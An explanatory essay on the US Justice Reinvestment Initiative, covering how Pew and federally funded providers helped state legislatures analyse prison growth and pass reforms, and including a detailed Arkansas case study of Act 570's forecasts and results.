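# Justice reinvestment: technical help for state legislators of both parties, and whether it could work for AI risk

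## What justice reinvestment is and who supplied the experts

Justice reinvestment means spending less on prisons and putting the savings into other ways of reducing crime. In the United States the term usually refers to one programme, the Justice Reinvestment Initiative (JRI), in which the federal government and the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large nonprofit, pay outside experts to help states rethink their sentencing and corrections policy. The help is free, but state leaders have to ask for it. The experts find out what is filling the state's prisons, present the findings to a bipartisan panel, and help turn the panel's recommendations into law. At least 35 states took part in some form between 2007 and 2017, including Texas, Oklahoma, Connecticut and Vermont.

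This kind of service is usually called technical assistance, which means expert work, such as data analysis, forecasts, policy options or help with drafting, that a government requests and receives for free. An organization that supplies it is called a provider. American governments receive a great deal of technical assistance. In criminal justice alone, the training and technical assistance grants that the Trump administration cancelled in April 2025 were originally worth more than $578 million, according to The Marshall Project (2025), which used a count by the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank. State legislators now have to make law on artificial intelligence with little expertise of their own. Whether a similar service could help them depends largely on why legislators trusted this one.

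### Why states wanted help

By the early 2000s, prisons were straining state budgets. They cost $54 billion a year, and a recession had just left many states with large deficits. The American prison population had grown from about 200,000 in the early 1970s to 1.3 million by 2003, and it reached about 1.6 million around 2007, according to *Justice Reinvestment*, a scholarly review of the movement (Sabol and Baumann, 2020).

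Some of that money went on people who had committed no new crime. About a third of those released from prison went back for technical violations, which are breaches of parole rules such as missing an appointment or failing a drug test. In California, parole violations accounted for 65 percent of new admissions and cost the state $1 billion a year. These figures come from Susan Tucker and Eric Cadora's *Justice Reinvestment* (2003), the essay that introduced the idea.

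A legislator would have had trouble finding out whether the same thing was happening in their own state. Most state legislatures meet for only part of the year and employ few analysts, and separate police, court, jail, prison and parole agencies hold the records needed to answer the question. An outside team that would combine those records for free was therefore appealing.

### The original proposal

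Tucker and Cadora worked at the Open Society Institute, the foundation chaired by the financier George Soros, and their proposal focused much more on neighbourhoods than on legislatures. They cited single blocks in Brooklyn whose residents cost the state over $1 million a year to imprison, and The Hill, a neighbourhood in New Haven, Connecticut, from which 387 people were imprisoned at a cost of $20 million a year. Nearly all of those people would eventually return to a neighbourhood weakened by their absence. Tucker and Cadora asked whether officials with $20 million a year to make The Hill safe would spend all of it on prison.

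Their answer had three steps: identify the prison spending that does no good, protect part of it from other uses, and invest it in the neighbourhoods that send the most people to prison. Local governments would receive the money the state would otherwise have spent imprisoning their residents, and could invest it in job training, drug treatment, preschools or housing. They could still send dangerous people to state prison, but the state would charge them for it. This was meant to correct a bad incentive. When the state pays for prison, a county saves money by sending someone there instead of supervising or treating them locally.

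Their best working example was Deschutes County, Oregon. Under a 1997 state law, the county took charge of juveniles who would otherwise have gone to state institutions. It received the roughly $50,000 a year that each of them would have cost, but had to pay for any it still sent to the state. Within a year, the number of its young people in state facilities fell by 72 percent. This result covers one county's juveniles, with no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of what would happen with adults across a whole state.

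The potential savings were also small for the task of rebuilding neighbourhoods. Sabol and Baumann cite an estimate by the policy scholar Mark Kleiman that halving the prison population, and paying for the extra treatment this would require, would save the states about $10 billion of the $50 billion they spent. That was about half of one percent of state expenditures. Savings are slow to appear because most of a prison's costs are fixed until the state closes it. Legislatures can also spend any savings on something else.

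### The first five states

Connecticut, Kansas, Texas, Rhode Island and Arizona started the first projects between 2004 and 2008. The Open Society foundation funded them at first, and Pew joined later. The JFA Institute, a criminal justice research firm, and the Council of State Governments did much of the technical work. At this stage the plan still included neighbourhoods. Analysts would help legislatures find savings, development experts would look for investments, and organizers would build demand for the money in the communities concerned.

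The legislative part went best. The early laws mostly aimed for fewer returns to prison for technical violations, parole hearings as soon as prisoners became eligible, and time off for good conduct. *Ending Mass Incarceration* (Austin, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) calls these measures low-hanging fruit. Supporters expected them to win votes from both parties and make bigger changes in sentencing possible.

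Reinvestment in communities hardly happened. Texas put several million dollars into a programme that sends nurses to low-income families. Connecticut eventually paid for transitional housing for people leaving prison. Kansas legislators proposed a project to revive neighbourhoods in Wichita, but budget cuts caused by the 2008 financial crisis stopped it. Sabol and Baumann found that none of these efforts led to sustained investment.

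### Who paid and who did the work

Pew took part through its Public Safety Performance Project, which *The National Summit on Justice Reinvestment and Public Safety* (Clement, Schwarzfeld and Thompson, 2011) lists among the movement's main partners. Pew funded the work and supplied some of the technical assistance. The other main funder was the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a grant-making office within the U.S. Department of Justice. Sabol and Baumann describe this pairing of a federal office and a private organization as rare, perhaps unique, in the department.

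The Council of State Governments (CSG) Justice Center appears most often as the provider. The council is an association of state governments, so state officials were already familiar with it. The second long-standing provider is the Crime and Justice Institute, a division of the nonprofit Community Resources for Justice, according to CSG Justice Center's *The Justice Reinvestment Initiative*. Later in the process, the Vera Institute of Justice, a national reform and research nonprofit, received federal grants to help states carry out and monitor their new laws.

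The Urban Institute, a research organization, won a competition to be the programme's assessor. Besides reporting on whether the programme worked, it was supposed to keep the providers faithful to the JRI model, review their judgments about which states were ready, and advise the Bureau, which had the right to review and approve the Institute's work. Sabol and Baumann call these roles potentially conflicting, which seems fair. They also note that independent reviews have been few and mostly critical. Much of the published writing about JRI comes from organizations that helped run it.

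Congress provided the first $10 million for JRI in 2010, in an appropriation for state work on criminal justice reform and on reducing reoffending. From 2010 to 2017 it appropriated about $138 million in total, and the Bureau added roughly $33 million from other grant programmes. Sabol and Baumann put the federal total at more than $160 million.

Counts of the states involved vary with the definition. The Urban Institute's reports cover 28 states for 2010 to 2016. Pew's summary, *Justice Reinvestment Offers a Bipartisan Approach to Public Safety Reform*, refers to more than 30 states that have enacted reforms since 2007, and the total number of participating states has since reached 44. In an early count by Austin and colleagues, about 18 of the 27 participating states had passed legislation. Most participating states had already enacted similar reforms before they joined, so it is hard to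 say how much of the legislation JRI caused.

### How the aim changed

The change shows in how the CSG Justice Center described its method. An early version had four steps, which included looking at prison spending in the communities to which prisoners return and reinvesting the state's savings in selected communities. Between 2008 and 2012, the Center replaced it with a three-step version that no longer mentioned communities: analyse data and develop options, adopt policies and "reinvestment strategies", and measure performance.

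In practice, JRI also moved away from neighbourhood investment. Austin and colleagues report that its analysts last used maps of where prisoners come from to argue for such investment in 2009, in Wisconsin, and that they mapped crime after that. Pennsylvania's 2012 law assigned the expected savings to victim services, a risk assessment tool for judges, local police, probation departments, and the state's own corrections and parole agencies.

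Sabol and Baumann give two reasons for the shift. One is what the federal government was willing to fund. From the mid-2000s the White House budget office pressed federal agencies to fund programmes with credible evidence behind them. Some kinds of treatment and supervision of offenders had such evidence, but neighbourhood reinvestment had little or none, and the Justice Department's online catalogue of evaluated programmes contained no example of it. A grant officer could therefore defend drug treatment for people on probation far more easily than a community loan fund.

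The other reason is that the providers' experience was with state agencies and research on reoffending. "We're not community redevelopment experts," one provider told Brown and colleagues, whose 2016 book Sabol and Baumann quote. The providers did not deny that poor neighbourhoods had great needs, but they said that state corrections systems had real weaknesses too, and that these were the ones they could help fix.

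This explanation is persuasive, but it rests on interviews and policy documents and is hard to test. It also doesn't quite fit the timing, since the wording began to change before Congress created a JRI budget in 2010, although the Bureau was already supporting the providers from other funds. Politics probably mattered too. Police, prosecutors and corrections officials have influence in every state capital, and money for their agencies helped win their support.

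### What the original advocates objected to

In *Ending Mass Incarceration*, written with eight others, Tucker and Cadora criticized what had become of justice reinvestment, which they had proposed. They gave JRI a good deal of credit for making state officials willing to consider smaller prison populations at all and for bringing conservative politicians into the discussion. But they thought it had settled for slower prison growth when the aim had been fewer prisoners. Their example was a package that JRI put to West Virginia's legislators in January 2013. The package's own proponents projected about as many prisoners in 2018 as in 2012.

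Part of the trouble, in their view, was JRI's emphasis on getting a bill passed. Shorter sentences for serious and violent crimes would reduce the prison population the most, but negotiators often dropped them first. The providers did not always resist this. In 2010 two bills in Congress would have created a JRI grant programme that gave top priority to keeping violent offenders in prison, and Sabol and Baumann record that CSG, Pew and the Urban Institute supported both. Neither bill reached a vote. More than half of state prisoners are serving time for violent crimes, so a programme on those terms could not have reduced the prison population much.

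The advocates also objected to who took part in the discussions. In Oklahoma in 2011, JRI's recommendations included more money for police and a veto for prosecutors over requests to modify sentences. Austin and colleagues say these concessions came before any local reform group had joined the discussion. The analysts then left after about six months, and often nobody in the state could check whether agencies were carrying out the law.

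Their most interesting criticism is that JRI's influence came from the providers' unusual access to state officials, and that this access led the providers to answer to those officials first. It is hard to see how they could have had the access without answering to officials first. Legislators might not have invited a team that came to organize their constituents or to demand that they halve the prison population.

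### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Justice Reinvestment Initiative (JRI)* page, last updated in November 2023, describes the program as it was before the recent cuts. The Bureau funded it with support from Pew and from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, and the CSG Justice Center and the Crime and Justice Institute staffed it. Since 2018 the Bureau has also used the JRI name for grants to state, local and tribal agencies for projects such as faster court processing, which are very different from what the 2003 essay proposed.

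In April 2025 the Justice Department ended 373 grants, originally worth about $820 million. Solomon and Pearl (2025) found in *DOJ Funding Update* that these included the grants to JRI's technical assistance providers. Amy Solomon previously ran the office that had awarded the grants. States that had passed JRI laws also lost the chance to receive up to $500,000 each to put them into effect. The department told Senator Charles Grassley that it had reviewed its grants to see whether each one advanced the administration's priorities, such as direct support for law enforcement.

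The CSG Justice Center (2025) said that federal money had let it help states for free for two decades, and that much of this support ended on April 22. Its advisory board chair, Cam Ward, a former Alabama legislator who ran the state's parole bureau, publicly warned that states could lose the momentum they had built. The Vera Institute of Justice, which lost its own grants, led a class action against the cuts. A court dismissed the case, which was on appeal by spring 2026.

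The White House asked Congress to abolish JRI for fiscal year 2026, but Congress instead cut its funding from $32 million to $19 million, according to Solomon and Pearl's *DOJ Budget in Focus* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* (2026) again requests no money for the programme. The department can also be slow to award money that Congress has appropriated. By April 2026, its main grant-making office had awarded only about 44 percent of its money for the previous fiscal year.

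Justice reinvestment work continues, at least at the CSG Justice Center. Its *2025 in Review* (2025) describes continuing projects with state leaders and names one state, West Virginia, where staff are helping state and county officials find out why the regional jails are overcrowded and what it costs to hold people there before trial.

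## The steps of a state engagement, from invitation to bill

Providers called their work in each state an engagement and divided it into two phases. In phase I, they analysed the state's data, helped its working group agree on recommendations, and stayed until the legislature had voted. In phase II, they helped state agencies carry out the new law.

Phase I followed the legislative calendar. Pew's staff described a typical year to Open Philanthropy, one of the project's funders, in *A conversation with the Pew Public Safety Performance Project* (2015). State leaders and Pew exchanged letters in late spring or early summer, and analysts studied the data until early autumn. The working group agreed on its recommendations by early winter, and legislators took up a bill a few months later. Some states needed longer, and the programme's guide for states, which the Urban Institute wrote for the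 Bureau of Justice Assistance in 2021, gives a range of eight months to two years.

### The letter of interest and the selection of states

Staff from a provider first talked with the governor's office, legislative leaders, judges and corrections officials to find out whether the state was ready. In a 2014 assessment of 17 participating states, the Urban Institute lists six things they looked for:

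- commitment from the state's leaders
- willingness to share data, and data good enough to analyse
- an influential person who would push for change
- the staff and computer systems to support the analysis
- a bipartisan working group, or plans for one
- some experience with practices that research supports

Providers also looked for states where prison populations and costs had risen sharply.

If the state seemed a good fit, its leaders sent a letter of interest to the Bureau and Pew. A CSG Justice Center handout for state officials lists the expected signatories as the governor, the chief justice, the senate president, the speaker of the house and the head of the corrections department. The public letter described the problem and set a timetable. A governor or speaker who had signed it could not easily dismiss the findings later as the other party's project.

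The provider then gave the Bureau and Pew a memo on the state's readiness, and they approved or rejected the request. They did not want to take on narrow problems that one agency could solve alone, such as how to divide cases among probation officers.

The programme favoured states that were likely to pass laws. Pew's staff told Open Philanthropy that they looked for places with supportive officials and enough political capital, and tried to keep a mix of regions and parties. They also estimated how much a success in one state might influence others. This was a sensible use of a small staff, but it makes the programme's record harder to interpret, because some states that passed laws with help might have passed them anyway.

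The invitation was also less spontaneous than the letter suggests. GiveWell's *Conversation with former Georgia State Representative Jay Neal about criminal justice reform* (2014) gives an example from Neal, who led the reform in Georgia. In 2010 he attended a Pew-sponsored conference on sentencing, where he heard about reforms in other states, mainly Texas. He recalled first hearing someone in the legislature mention the need for reform just after that conference. When the new governor, Nathan Deal, considered asking the State Bar to support the work, Neal proposed Pew instead. Pew then helped write the 2011 bill that created Georgia's working group, and supported its passage.

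So Pew had helped create demand for its own services. Georgia's elected leaders still had to ask for the help, and could have refused it. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, found Neal through Pew, so his account is probably more favourable than average.

### The working group

States set up working groups by statute or executive order, or gave the job to an existing commission. Legislators, judges or executive officials usually chaired them. Louisiana's group, formed in 2016, included the corrections secretary, the chief justice, a sheriff, a district attorney, a public defender, legislators from both chambers and a minister from the Louisiana Family Forum, a conservative Christian organization.

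A group typically met between four and ten times. It began by agreeing on its goals, spent one to three meetings on data and expert testimony, and then worked on possible policies and final recommendations. The choice of members affected what happened to those recommendations. According to the guide for states, legislators might reject sentencing proposals if no prosecutor had helped write them.

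The providers called the result a consensus, meaning that most of the group thought the package as a whole would improve the system. A sheriff or prosecutor who lost on a particular point could still fight it in the legislature.

Since each interest had only one or two seats in the group, the providers also consulted people outside it. In Oregon in 2018, CSG Justice Center staff visited 22 counties. In West Virginia, the analysts held more than 84 focus groups and meetings with judges, prosecutors, probation officers, victims' advocates, treatment providers and others.

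### Joining the records and finding the drivers

The analysts asked for five to ten years of records on individual cases. Each agency usually had records of only part of a person's case. A prison's records might show that someone had come back from parole, while only the parole agency's records showed whether that person had committed a new crime or missed appointments. By matching records across agencies, the analysts could follow people from arrest to sentencing, prison, release and sometimes back to prison, and count how many took each route.

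Many states had never combined data from different agencies. Hawaii's agencies kept their data in separate systems, and the state could not afford to build a shared one, but the analysts could still combine the files for a study. In West Virginia, they used more than 650,000 individual records from corrections, parole, the state police and the FBI.

They looked for drivers, which are measured causes of prison growth, such as more admissions for parole violations or longer stays. In North Carolina, more than half of the people entering prison had lost their probation, and three-quarters of those had committed only technical violations. In Maryland, prisoners who won parole left an average of nine months after they became eligible. In New Hampshire, which had one of the lowest crime rates in the country, parole violators rose from 35 to 43 percent of prison admissions between 2000 and 2009.

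Findings like these were politically useful because a legislator who believed in long sentences for serious crimes could accept the North Carolina result, and vote to act on it, without giving up that belief.

In Pennsylvania, the analysts presented a preliminary analysis to the working group, followed by two more rounds and a final summary. They asked key stakeholders for comments before each presentation, which let agencies correct mistakes and probably made them less likely to attack the numbers in public.

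Working group members then chose among policies that addressed the drivers, and could adapt those policies to local politics. North Carolina's officials wanted to move people serving misdemeanour sentences from state prisons to county jails. After talks with the counties, the officials made the scheme voluntary for counties and agreed to pay those that took part.

The providers emphasized that they tailored their work to each state, but the states' results were very similar. In the Urban Institute's count, all 17 states identified people losing their probation or parole as a driver, and 14 identified sentencing. Sixteen adopted tools for assessing the risk that a person will reoffend, and 15 adopted milder penalties for technical violations, such as a few days in jail. States with similar laws may have similar problems, but the analysts may also have tended to find the problems they already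 knew how to solve.

### How the forecasts worked

The number of people in prison is roughly the number who enter each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. If 6,000 people enter a state's prisons each year and stay for an average of 2.5 years, the prisons will hold about 15,000 people. This is a good first estimate, but it is exact only when admissions and lengths of stay have been steady for some time.

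Suppose 2,000 of those 6,000 people are technical violators who stay for one year, and a new law cuts their stay to three months. They would fill 500 beds instead of 2,000, so the law would save 1,500 beds.

| | Admissions a year | Stay before | Prisoners before | Stay after | Prisoners after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical violators | 2,000 | 1 year | 2,000 | 3 months | 500 |
| Everyone else | 4,000 | 3.25 years | 13,000 | 3.25 years | 13,000 |
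| All prisoners | 6,000 | 2.5 years | 15,000 | 2.25 years | 13,500 |

The savings take time to appear. If the law covers only people who enter prison after it takes effect, the prison population doesn't change for the first three months, because no new arrival reaches the earlier release date before then. It then falls steadily until the end of the first year, when the last people under the old rule leave.

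Cuts to long sentences take much longer to show a result. A law that cut a ten-year stay to eight years for 200 people a year would eventually free 400 beds, but the first only after eight years. This may be another reason early laws focused on technical violations, since the legislators who voted for them could expect to see results while still in office.

The analysts first produced or adopted a baseline forecast of the prison population over the next five to ten years if no law changed. They then estimated the population under the proposed policies and counted the difference as the effect of the reform. In South Carolina, the baseline forecast for 2014 was 27,903 prisoners. With the state's 2010 reform law, the forecast was 26,117, a reduction of 1,786 people, or 6.4 percent. The analysts expected this to save the state $241 million over five years. Such savings forecasts could include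 the cost of both running prisons and building new ones.

The law's estimated effect depends on the baseline. Suppose that admissions in the invented state would have grown by 2 percent a year without the new law. After five years the baseline would be about 16,600 prisoners, and the forecast with the law would be about 14,900. If the state ends up with 14,900 prisoners, its leaders can say that the law kept about 1,700 people out of prison. But if admissions would have stayed flat without the law, the state would have had 15,000 prisoners anyway, and the law reduced that number by only about 100. No one can tell from the final count alone whether admissions would have grown.

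The analysts also had to guess how people would behave. The effect of a legal limit on the length of a stay is fairly predictable, but the effect of a law that encourages judges to follow guidelines depends on the judges. Open Philanthropy (2014), which reviewed Pew's project while arranging a $3 million grant, reports that Pew considered how good the data were, how firmly a policy would bind the officials concerned, and how well they were likely to carry it out. The model behind Pew's 2011 forecast for Arkansas left out most indirect effects, such as new crimes by people released earlier, but Pew's later simulations accounted for them.

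### Drafting and passing the bill

Some working groups wrote the bill themselves. In other states, the group's legislators wrote it with the provider and the legislature's own lawyers. In Georgia, Pew's staff helped design and draft three bills and did some of the legal and clerical work. Neal thought one of Pew's strengths was that state policymakers still controlled the decisions.

Once a bill existed, legislators and interest groups asked for changes, and the analysts estimated how each would affect the prison population. In the invented state, exempting half of the technical violators from the three-month limit would reduce the saving from 1,500 beds to 750. A sponsor who knew this could decide whether the exemption would gain enough votes to justify the smaller saving. Pew's staff also spent time in state capitals answering legislators' questions about the bill.

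Much of the other work was persuasion. In Georgia, some sheriffs and district attorneys thought the state was trying to push its costs onto the counties. Pew helped organize small meetings where they could explain their concerns. The sheriffs' association came to support the bill after legislators added several provisions, including electronic transfer of sentencing documents, which moved prisoners from county jails to state custody faster.

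The district attorneys won a bigger concession. They kept changes to mandatory minimum sentences out of the final bill, and most of them then accepted it.

Pew also brought in outside speakers. About two-thirds of Georgia's legislators were conservatives, and Pew introduced them to Jerry Madden, who had chaired the corrections committee in the Texas House, and to Right on Crime, a campaign that makes the conservative case for criminal justice reform. Pew's staff shared research with local media and submitted opinion articles, and the coverage was largely positive. The bill passed unanimously in 2012.

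### Phase II

To get help with implementation, state leaders had to apply again by writing another letter to the Bureau. The provider then checked that the state had finished its analysis, agreed on how to reinvest the savings and won broad support for the changes, and that it could track the results. Help usually continued for two or three years. The Bureau also gave states grants, which averaged $325,000 in the early years and mostly paid for training.

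The provider and the state listed every task the law required and the agency responsible for each. A new council, often with some members of the original working group, monitored progress. Missouri's council included legislators from both parties, a supreme court judge, the heads of several state departments, and representatives of the sheriffs and police chiefs.

This phase sometimes uncovered problems that no bill could have fixed. Mississippi's law required officials to use risk assessments when planning how to supervise people. The Crime and Justice Institute tested the state's existing assessment and found that it did not accurately predict who would reoffend or return to prison, so the Institute designed a new one and trained staff to use it. In Idaho, the CSG Justice Center found that the prison system's rehabilitation programmes had little evidence behind them. The state replaced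 them with five core programmes, offered in all of its prisons.

### Who could lobby, and with whose money

Unless Congress has authorized it, federal law bars anyone from using federally appropriated money to lobby officials, including state officials, for or against legislation. Federal grant rules also bar nonprofits from charging the government for attempts to influence a state bill, but they allow a nonprofit to present technical facts on the subject of its grant when a legislature makes a documented request.

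Charities have more freedom with private money. A public charity may lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its activities, or it may choose a fixed spending limit, which is $1 million a year for the largest organizations. Private foundations pay a heavy tax on lobbying. Pew was once a group of private foundations, but it became a public charity in 2004, so it can lobby within these limits.

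Some activities do not count as lobbying under the tax rules. One is technical advice that a government body or legislative committee has requested in writing. The letter of interest resembles such a request, although its signers were individual leaders, not a body or committee. Another exempt activity is "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". It may argue for a particular view if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to make up their own minds and does not directly urge them to contact legislators.

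JRI's two funders divided the costs accordingly. Federal money paid for data analysis and implementation. According to the guide for states, it did not pay for drafting legislation, or for advancing a bill with talking points, testimony, bill summaries or opinion polls. Private money paid for that work. In some states, Pew worked directly until the governor signed the bill, then handed over to a federally funded provider. In others, the CSG Justice Center carried out phase I with money from both funders.

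The line between explaining data and winning support for a bill was not very clear in practice, though it was easier to draw in the accounts. The federally funded tasks in the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Training & Technical Assistance* (2012) include building consensus around "the best solutions for the state". An analyst who shows a sceptical sheriff why the prisons are full may be doing both.

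### Whether the help was nonpartisan

The CSG Justice Center describes its advice as nonpartisan, and the Urban Institute calls the providers neutral third parties. They were nonpartisan in that they did not favour either party. Pew worked for a Democratic governor in Arkansas and a Republican one in Georgia, and the letter of interest required support from both parties.

The providers were not neutral about prison policy. Before recommending a state, a provider checked that its leaders shared JRI's goals. A legislature that wanted longer sentences and more prisons would probably have failed this check. Pew's board also held its project accountable for helping states adopt reforms, so the project's staff had good reason to want an engagement to end in a bill.

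The process still gave legislators several reasons to trust the providers. State leaders had invited them. The figures came from the state's own agencies, whose officials had a chance to check them, and local people decided which policies to recommend. Legislators could also drop the parts they disliked, as Georgia's did with the part on mandatory minimum sentences.

Other parts were plainly advocacy. In Arkansas, Pew hired Cranford Johnson Robinson Woods, a communications firm, to do government and public relations work for the reform. The firm's lead staff member on the project was married to Grant Tennille, the governor's deputy chief of staff, who was trying to win prosecutors over to the bill. Tennille disclosed this in GiveWell's *Conversation with Grant Tennille about criminal justice reform* (2014). He also said that Pew played no significant role in advocacy beyond informing stakeholders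 and helping legislators, which is hard to reconcile with hiring the firm.

Pew also paid some of the people who made the case for reform. Open Philanthropy reports that Pew gave money and other support to what it called nontraditional allies: people in business and law enforcement, victims of crime, and groups on the right. One of those groups was the Texas Public Policy Foundation, which ran Right on Crime. Adam Gelb, who directed Pew's project, acknowledged in GiveWell's *A Conversation with Adam Gelb on August 23, 2013* (2013) that Right on Crime received financial and strategic support from Pew. A Georgia legislator who heard the same message from Pew's analysts and from Right on Crime could easily have taken them for two independent sources.

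*Conservatives and Criminal Justice*, in National Affairs, traces Right on Crime to a small group of reformers on the right who had started many years earlier, and credits Pew with strategically financing them. Pew's money seems to have helped an existing view reach many more people, so the payments don't mean that Pew bought the conservatives' opinions. Still, legislators needed to know about the payments to judge how much weight to give the endorsements.

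We can't easily tell how much the campaigning mattered, because Pew was involved almost everywhere. Of the 27 states that passed justice reinvestment laws from 2007 to 2013, Open Philanthropy found only one, Delaware, where Pew neither paid for the help nor provided it. The Vera Institute did the work there with federal money alone. Delaware is one small state with a supportive governor, so this is only weak evidence that the analysis could sometimes be enough without the campaigning.

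Georgia's council later worked without Pew when it turned to helping people after their release from prison. Members leaned towards the subjects they already knew and had trouble deciding what to do first. They eventually hired Dennis Schrantz, a consultant who had worked on the issue around the country. Neal said this outside view helped them look beyond their own interests and compare Georgia's policies with the evidence.

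## Arkansas, 2011: a forecast, its reversal and the question of credit

Arkansas is where we can see most clearly how well one of these forecasts held up. Open Philanthropy chose the state fairly arbitrarily and examined the main assumptions behind the forecast for Arkansas to decide how far to trust Pew's figures. The state's own forecasters later compared several of those assumptions with what had happened.

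By 2010 Arkansas had about 16,000 prisoners, more than twice as many as in 1990, and its annual corrections budget had grown from $45 million to over $349 million. The prisons were so full that about 2,000 people with state sentences were waiting in county jails. According to the Urban Institute's *JRI State Assessment Report*, Governor Mike Beebe had set up a task force in 2009, but it mainly led the state to pay counties more for holding state prisoners. Arkansas joined JRI that November.

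Beebe's reasons were mostly financial. Grant Tennille, his deputy chief of staff, told GiveWell that Beebe's views on punishment were close to the usual "lock 'em up" attitude in Arkansas. But the state had a budget crisis, and Beebe had promised to abolish nearly all of the sales tax on groceries.

A working group of 17 people met monthly from March 2010 to January 2011. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Consensus Report of the Arkansas Working Group on Sentencing and Corrections* (2011) lists three causes of prison growth: judges used probation too little, sentences for nonviolent offences had become longer, and prisoners were starting parole late. The group's recommendations became Senate Bill 750. Prosecutors opposed it at first, but their association eventually endorsed it, as did the sheriffs' and police chiefs' associations, according to Right on Crime. The bill passed the Senate unanimously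 and the House by 79 votes to 14. Beebe signed it into law as Act 570 on 22 March 2011.

### What the forecast assumed

The prison population had grown from 14,686 in 2008 to 16,147 in 2010. The baseline forecast for 2015 was 19,222 prisoners. The forecast with the law was 16,279, which was 2,943 (15.3 percent) lower.

Even with the law, Arkansas was therefore forecast to have slightly more prisoners in 2015 than in 2010. The entire saving would come from avoided growth. The same is true of the longer forecast in a brief by the Pew Charitable Trusts, which projected 21,767 prisoners in 2020 without the law and 18,565 with it, and put the avoided cost at $875 million.

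Pew expected the law to save 2,541 beds in its first year. Three measures accounted for 2,037 of them.

The largest was supposed to get prisoners out on time. Under Arkansas's presumptive parole rule, prisoners who had served the required share of their sentence should go free unless there was a specific reason to keep them, such as bad behaviour. But 55 percent stayed longer, by an average of 6.2 months, and in most cases the state had no record of why. Pew thought that some were stuck in county jails, where parole reviews often ran late, that some had misbehaved, and that the parole board was not always applying the rule properly. The bill allowed people to go straight from jail to parole, had staff start preparing for hearings earlier, and required the board to report how many hearings took place on time.

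Pew assumed that after these changes only 25 percent of prisoners would stay late, and only by three months. For every 100 prisoners, the total delay would fall from 341 months (55 × 6.2) to 75 months (25 × 3), a cut of 78 percent. Pew estimated that this would save 967 beds. The assumption was ambitious because it roughly halved both the number of people who wait and the length of their wait, and the two effects multiply.

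The second measure concerned sentencing, and Pew expected it to save 674 beds. Arkansas had voluntary sentencing guidelines, and the bill kept them voluntary. It merged two forms, so that judges had to justify any departure from the guidelines on the same form where they recorded the sentence, and it made the state publish which counties departed from them most. Pew assumed that this would cut sentences for lower-level crimes by 20 percent, back to their 2002 level. Open Philanthropy was unsure how much a form could influence judges, but it accepted the estimate because full compliance would have saved about six times as many beds.

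Pew estimated that the third measure, earned discharge, would save 396 prison beds. Parolees would get two days' credit for each day they followed the rules, which could halve their time on parole. This would reduce the prison population indirectly, because a parolee who committed a new felony could have to serve the rest of the old sentence in prison as well as any new one, while someone who had already finished parole would face only the new sentence. Pew based its estimate on the number of people whose parole was revoked in 2009 for a new crime committed in the second half of their term.

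Open Philanthropy considered this the most mechanical of the three estimates and the least likely to be far too high. But it noted that the beds saved came from shorter stays for people who had committed another crime. This was a reliable way to save beds, though legislators might find it hard to defend after a notorious case.

The forecast also put the savings too early. The model counted a saved bed in the year a prisoner entered, although the bed would not be empty until the prisoner left, which could be much later. Open Philanthropy guessed that this brought the savings forward by up to a couple of years. Overall, it thought Pew had made an honest and perhaps slightly optimistic attempt. It also warned that a governor who disliked the reform could easily reverse the parole measure.

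### Why the prison population fell

At first the forecast seemed accurate. The prison population fell by 8.9 percent between 2011 and 2012, slightly more than Pew had predicted, according to Open Philanthropy. By the autumn of 2012 only about 300 state prisoners were waiting in county jails, down from a peak of 2,500. The state's payments to counties for holding state prisoners fell from $15.9 million to $9.6 million in a year. Arkansas put $2.4 million into housing, treatment and electronic monitoring for people leaving prison or under supervision.

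The largest measure in the forecast seems to have contributed little to this. *Ten-Year Adult Secure Population Projection* (Ware and Ocker, 2014) compared the assumptions behind Act 570 with the state's prison records. Ware and Ocker both worked at JFA Associates, which forecasts prison populations for Arkansas. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the last is the product of those two.

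| | Share released late | Average delay (months) | Months of delay per 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 57.2% | 6.2 | 355 |
| 2011 | 51.8% | 5.8 | 300 |
| 2012 | 48.2% | 7.0 | 337 |
| 2013 | 44.2% | 8.6 | 380 |
| Assumed under the law | 25% | 3.0 | 75 |

Fewer people were leaving late, but those who did had waited longer. Total delay had fallen by only 5 percent by 2012, and a year later it was higher than before the law. These figures may somewhat understate the reform's effect, because they count a delay only when the prisoner leaves. If the parole board released people who had waited for years, the average delay would rise even as the backlog shrank. Still, the result is far from a 78 percent cut. Pew had told Open Philanthropy that the state was halfway to its target six months after the bill passed, with 47 percent of prisoners staying an average of 4.2 months late, but that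 progress evidently did not last.

Sentences did not fall as expected either. Arkansas ranks felonies by seriousness from level 1 to level 10, and Pew had assumed sentences would fall at levels 1 to 5. Between 2010 and 2012 the average sentence for new crimes fell by 20 percent at level 3, as Pew had assumed, but rose at levels 4 and 5. Other figures in the same report, which also include people whose probation was revoked, show falls of less than 10 percent at all three levels. Judges only started using the new form in January 2012, so these figures are an early test.

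The change was in prison admissions, which fell from 7,667 in 2010 to 6,163 in 2012. About 70 percent of that drop was in parolees returning to prison, who fell in number from 2,691 to 1,639. Returned parolees stayed for an average of about 19 months, so this drop in returns would eventually free about 1,700 beds. By the state's count, the prison population fell by about 1,550 over those two years, and fewer returns from parole could account for nearly all of that decline.

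Act 570 probably helped reduce returns, because it encouraged officers to respond to violations with milder penalties first. But three-quarters of the drop came in 2011, and most of the law did not take effect until late July that year. Officers may have changed their habits early because they knew the law was coming. They may also have been enforcing parole less strictly for other reasons. The total came out close to the forecast even though its two largest assumptions were failing, so anyone who checked only the total would have had too much confidence in the model.

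### The murder of Forrest Abrams

On 10 May 2013 a gunman killed 18-year-old Forrest Abrams in Little Rock. Darrell Dennis, a parolee, was later convicted of the murder. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2013) reported that since his release in late 2008 Dennis had absconded from parole eight times and accumulated at least 14 arrests and 10 new felony charges. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, he had not faced a revocation hearing, held to decide whether to send a parolee back to prison, until police arrested him for the murder.

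In June the Arkansas Board of Corrections, which oversees both the prisons and the parole agency, tightened its rules. Officers now had to request a revocation hearing for any parolee who faced a felony charge or had disappeared for more than 180 days. Parolees charged with violent felonies had to wait in jail for their hearings.

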